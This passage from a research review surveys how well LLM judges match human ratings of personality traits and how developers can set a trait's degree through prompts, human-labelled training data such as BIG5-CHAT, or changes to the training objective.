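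Studies closer to personality and style suggest the same. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge's ratings for "Agreement" had a rank correlation of 0.70 with those of 16 experts, but its average rating was 3.50 out of 5, compared with 4.59 for the experts. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) also found that models and people agreed more on the order of trait scores than on their level. For Big Five ratings in *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a judge matched a human annotator exactly in 62% of cases and came within one point in 88%.

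The error can go in either direction. In *MAGIC* (2025), model graders gave essays scores near the average, while people used a wider range. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of emotional expression differed more between steering methods than people's ratings did. A correction that works for one task may therefore make grading less accurate on another.

Newer judge models' ratings still don't match people's ratings well. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated answers by 25 models, and 151 people rated a sample of the same answers. The correlation between the judges' and people's average scores for each model was 0.63 for guardedness and 0.25 for deference, with a mean of 0.51 across five traits.

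The mismatch between the judges' ratings and the human ratings is only partly due to the judges, because people often disagreed with one another. Given how unreliable the human averages were, even a perfect judge's ratings would have correlated with them at only about 0.56 to 0.79, depending on the trait. However, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. People seem to have judged verbosity by more than length.

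Judges may score more accurately when given real examples that people have rated. For *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people rated 36 replies and explained their ratings. The judge received three relevant examples from this set with each new reply, and the researchers compared its scores with the average of five human ratings on separate replies. Researchers could also fit a rising curve from judge scores to human ratings, as Persona Dosing does from flow times to judge scores. This would correct a judge whose scores were consistently too high, but not one that ranked the replies in the wrong order.

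### Asking for a number

A much easier way to request a degree is to state it in the prompt. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, gave three models a level from 0 to 90 for one trait, held the other four traits at 50, and had the models fill in personality questionnaires. The correlation between the requested level and the questionnaire score was mostly above 0.85. But correlation doesn't measure how much the score changed, so a model whose score rose only from 2.9 to 3.1 over the full range of requests could have the same correlation.

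When the levels had to match real people, the prompts worked poorly. Seventeen graduate students took a questionnaire, and the models received their scores as instructions. The typical error was about 1.8, hardly better than the 2.0 or so that Cho and Cheong expected from random scores. In conversations between two simulated people, judge models decided which person had more of a trait or whether they were equal. They were right 35% to 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Levels from 0 to 10 generally worked better than finer scales.

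Specifying the degree of a trait in words is no more reliable than using numbers. In Dai, Shie and colleagues' *Profile-LLM* (2025), Gemma 3 27B chose the extraverted option in 18% of multiple-choice situations without a personality prompt. The share rose to 72% with a prompt for "a bit" of extraversion and to 90% with "very", so "a bit" produced three quarters of the increase that "very" did. For openness, the two prompts gave almost the same result. These figures measure how often the model chose the extraverted option, not how extraverted any single choice was.

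Prompts can also have too little effect. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models imitate people near the middle of a trait's range more convincingly than people at the extremes. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025), several models wrote highly agreeable text when told to write with low agreeableness.

Calibration could help here too. If a request for 30 produces a measured score of 60, a developer who wants a score of 30 can try requesting lower numbers. This would fail wherever neighbouring numbers produce the same behaviour.

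### Learning the degree from people

Human writing could supply the reference degree. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with 846,304 Facebook posts whose writers had numerical scores on the Big Five traits, but reduced each score to "high" or "low" before training models to imitate the writers. Those models guided Llama 3 as it wrote 100,000 short dialogues, so the final training data are synthetic and contain no intermediate trait levels.

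Two Llama models learned from the dialogues, either by imitation or through DPO, which used the answer for the opposite level as the rejected answer. The table shows the 70-billion-parameter model's averages over the five traits. Questionnaire scores range from 1 to 5. The model's reasoning score was 54.5 without any personality instruction.

| Method | Questionnaire, "high" | Questionnaire, "low" | Reasoning, "high" | Reasoning, "low" |
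|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 5.0 | 1.6 | 49.7 | 50.1 |
| Imitation | 5.0 | 1.3 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| DPO | 5.0 | 1.4 | 48.3 | 53.4 |

A score of 5.0 means that the model gave the most extreme answer to essentially every question, which an author with merely above-average extraversion would not do. Imitation, a matching objective, produced scores as extreme as DPO did, so human-based data don't produce a human degree of a trait once the labels no longer record that degree. The comparison can't show whether DPO exaggerates more, because every method reached the top of the questionnaire's scale.

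Imitation did reproduce the correlations between human traits better than prompting, and it preserved reasoning. When told to be highly neurotic, the imitation model scored 59% on mathematics and the DPO model scored 22%. Training on the authors' original numerical scores would be a fairer test of whether human writing can teach degree.

### Changing the objective

Developers who want to keep a distinguishability objective could modify it in several ways. Researchers have only partly tested most of these changes on language models.

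| Change | What it corrects | What it costs | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded contrasts | Rewards for going past a requested middle level | Reliable examples of each level, and some variety | In use, but rarely separated from other changes |
| A matching term | Drift away from real examples | Examples at the right degree | Imitation compared with contrast, but few tests of the two combined |
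| A stronger anchor | Large changes of any kind | Slower correction of a model that is too weak | Restarting from the initial model stopped most growth of traits |
| A cap on the reward | Growth without limit | A separate cap for each trait | A capped form of preference training exists, but its test didn't cover traits |
| Strength chosen on held-out data | A wrong average degree, whatever the cause | New measurements for each model and trait | Tested for steering |

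Graded contrasts work only if the observer can tell neighbouring levels apart, and judges and classifiers seem least reliable in the middle of a scale. Gu and colleagues used a five-grade reward, and Lu and colleagues trained on harmless lookalikes. Both approaches contrasted similar examples, but neither experiment isolated the effect of how close the examples were.

AC-GAN showed that adding a matching term doesn't remove the pressure to be recognisable. Maiya and colleagues included one in their character training but didn't train a version without it. BIG5-CHAT suggests that label quality will matter at least as much as the term's weight.

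A stronger anchor limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. In the earlier example of an unbounded likelihood ratio, training moves the centre of the outputs up by 1/β, wherever it starts. Suppose people centre on 1 and β is 10. A model that starts at 1 ends up at 1.1, which is hardly noticeable, but a model that starts at 0.5 reaches only 0.6 and remains too weak. To choose a β that brings the centre to 1, the developer has to know where it starts. Roe and colleagues' restarts suggest that keeping the same anchor throughout training is a simpler precaution.

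Training with a capped reward can still raise a trait's average strength. Suppose a model starts with the same bell curve as people, centred on 1, and its reward stops rising at 1. Outputs below 1 earn less than the rest, so a strong enough reward makes the model drop that lower half. The average then rises to 1.8, even though the model's strongest outputs are no stronger than people's. The reward therefore has to fall again beyond the target, as Chang and colleagues' does, or include deductions like those that Zhu and colleagues used against forced personalisation.

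All of these changes require the developer to set numbers, such as β, the cap or the length of training. The developer can choose them by measuring the trait on new prompts and keeping the version closest to the reference degree. RLCD's developers instead chose mostly by the highest average reward. Dai and colleagues tried something similar to measuring the trait, but with prompts. They used an automatic search to rewrite a prompt so that a trait became as strong as possible, and stopped the search early to get intermediate levels. Openness, extraversion and neuroticism rose steadily during the search, but agreeableness and conscientiousness soon levelled off, which left few levels to choose from.

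A developer who saves copies of a model throughout training could choose the copy that shows the trait to the right degree, without changing the training objective. The developer would have to measure each copy's coherence and side effects as well as the trait. If every copy that reaches the right degree also rambles or has picked up a verbal tic, the developer will have to change the objective.
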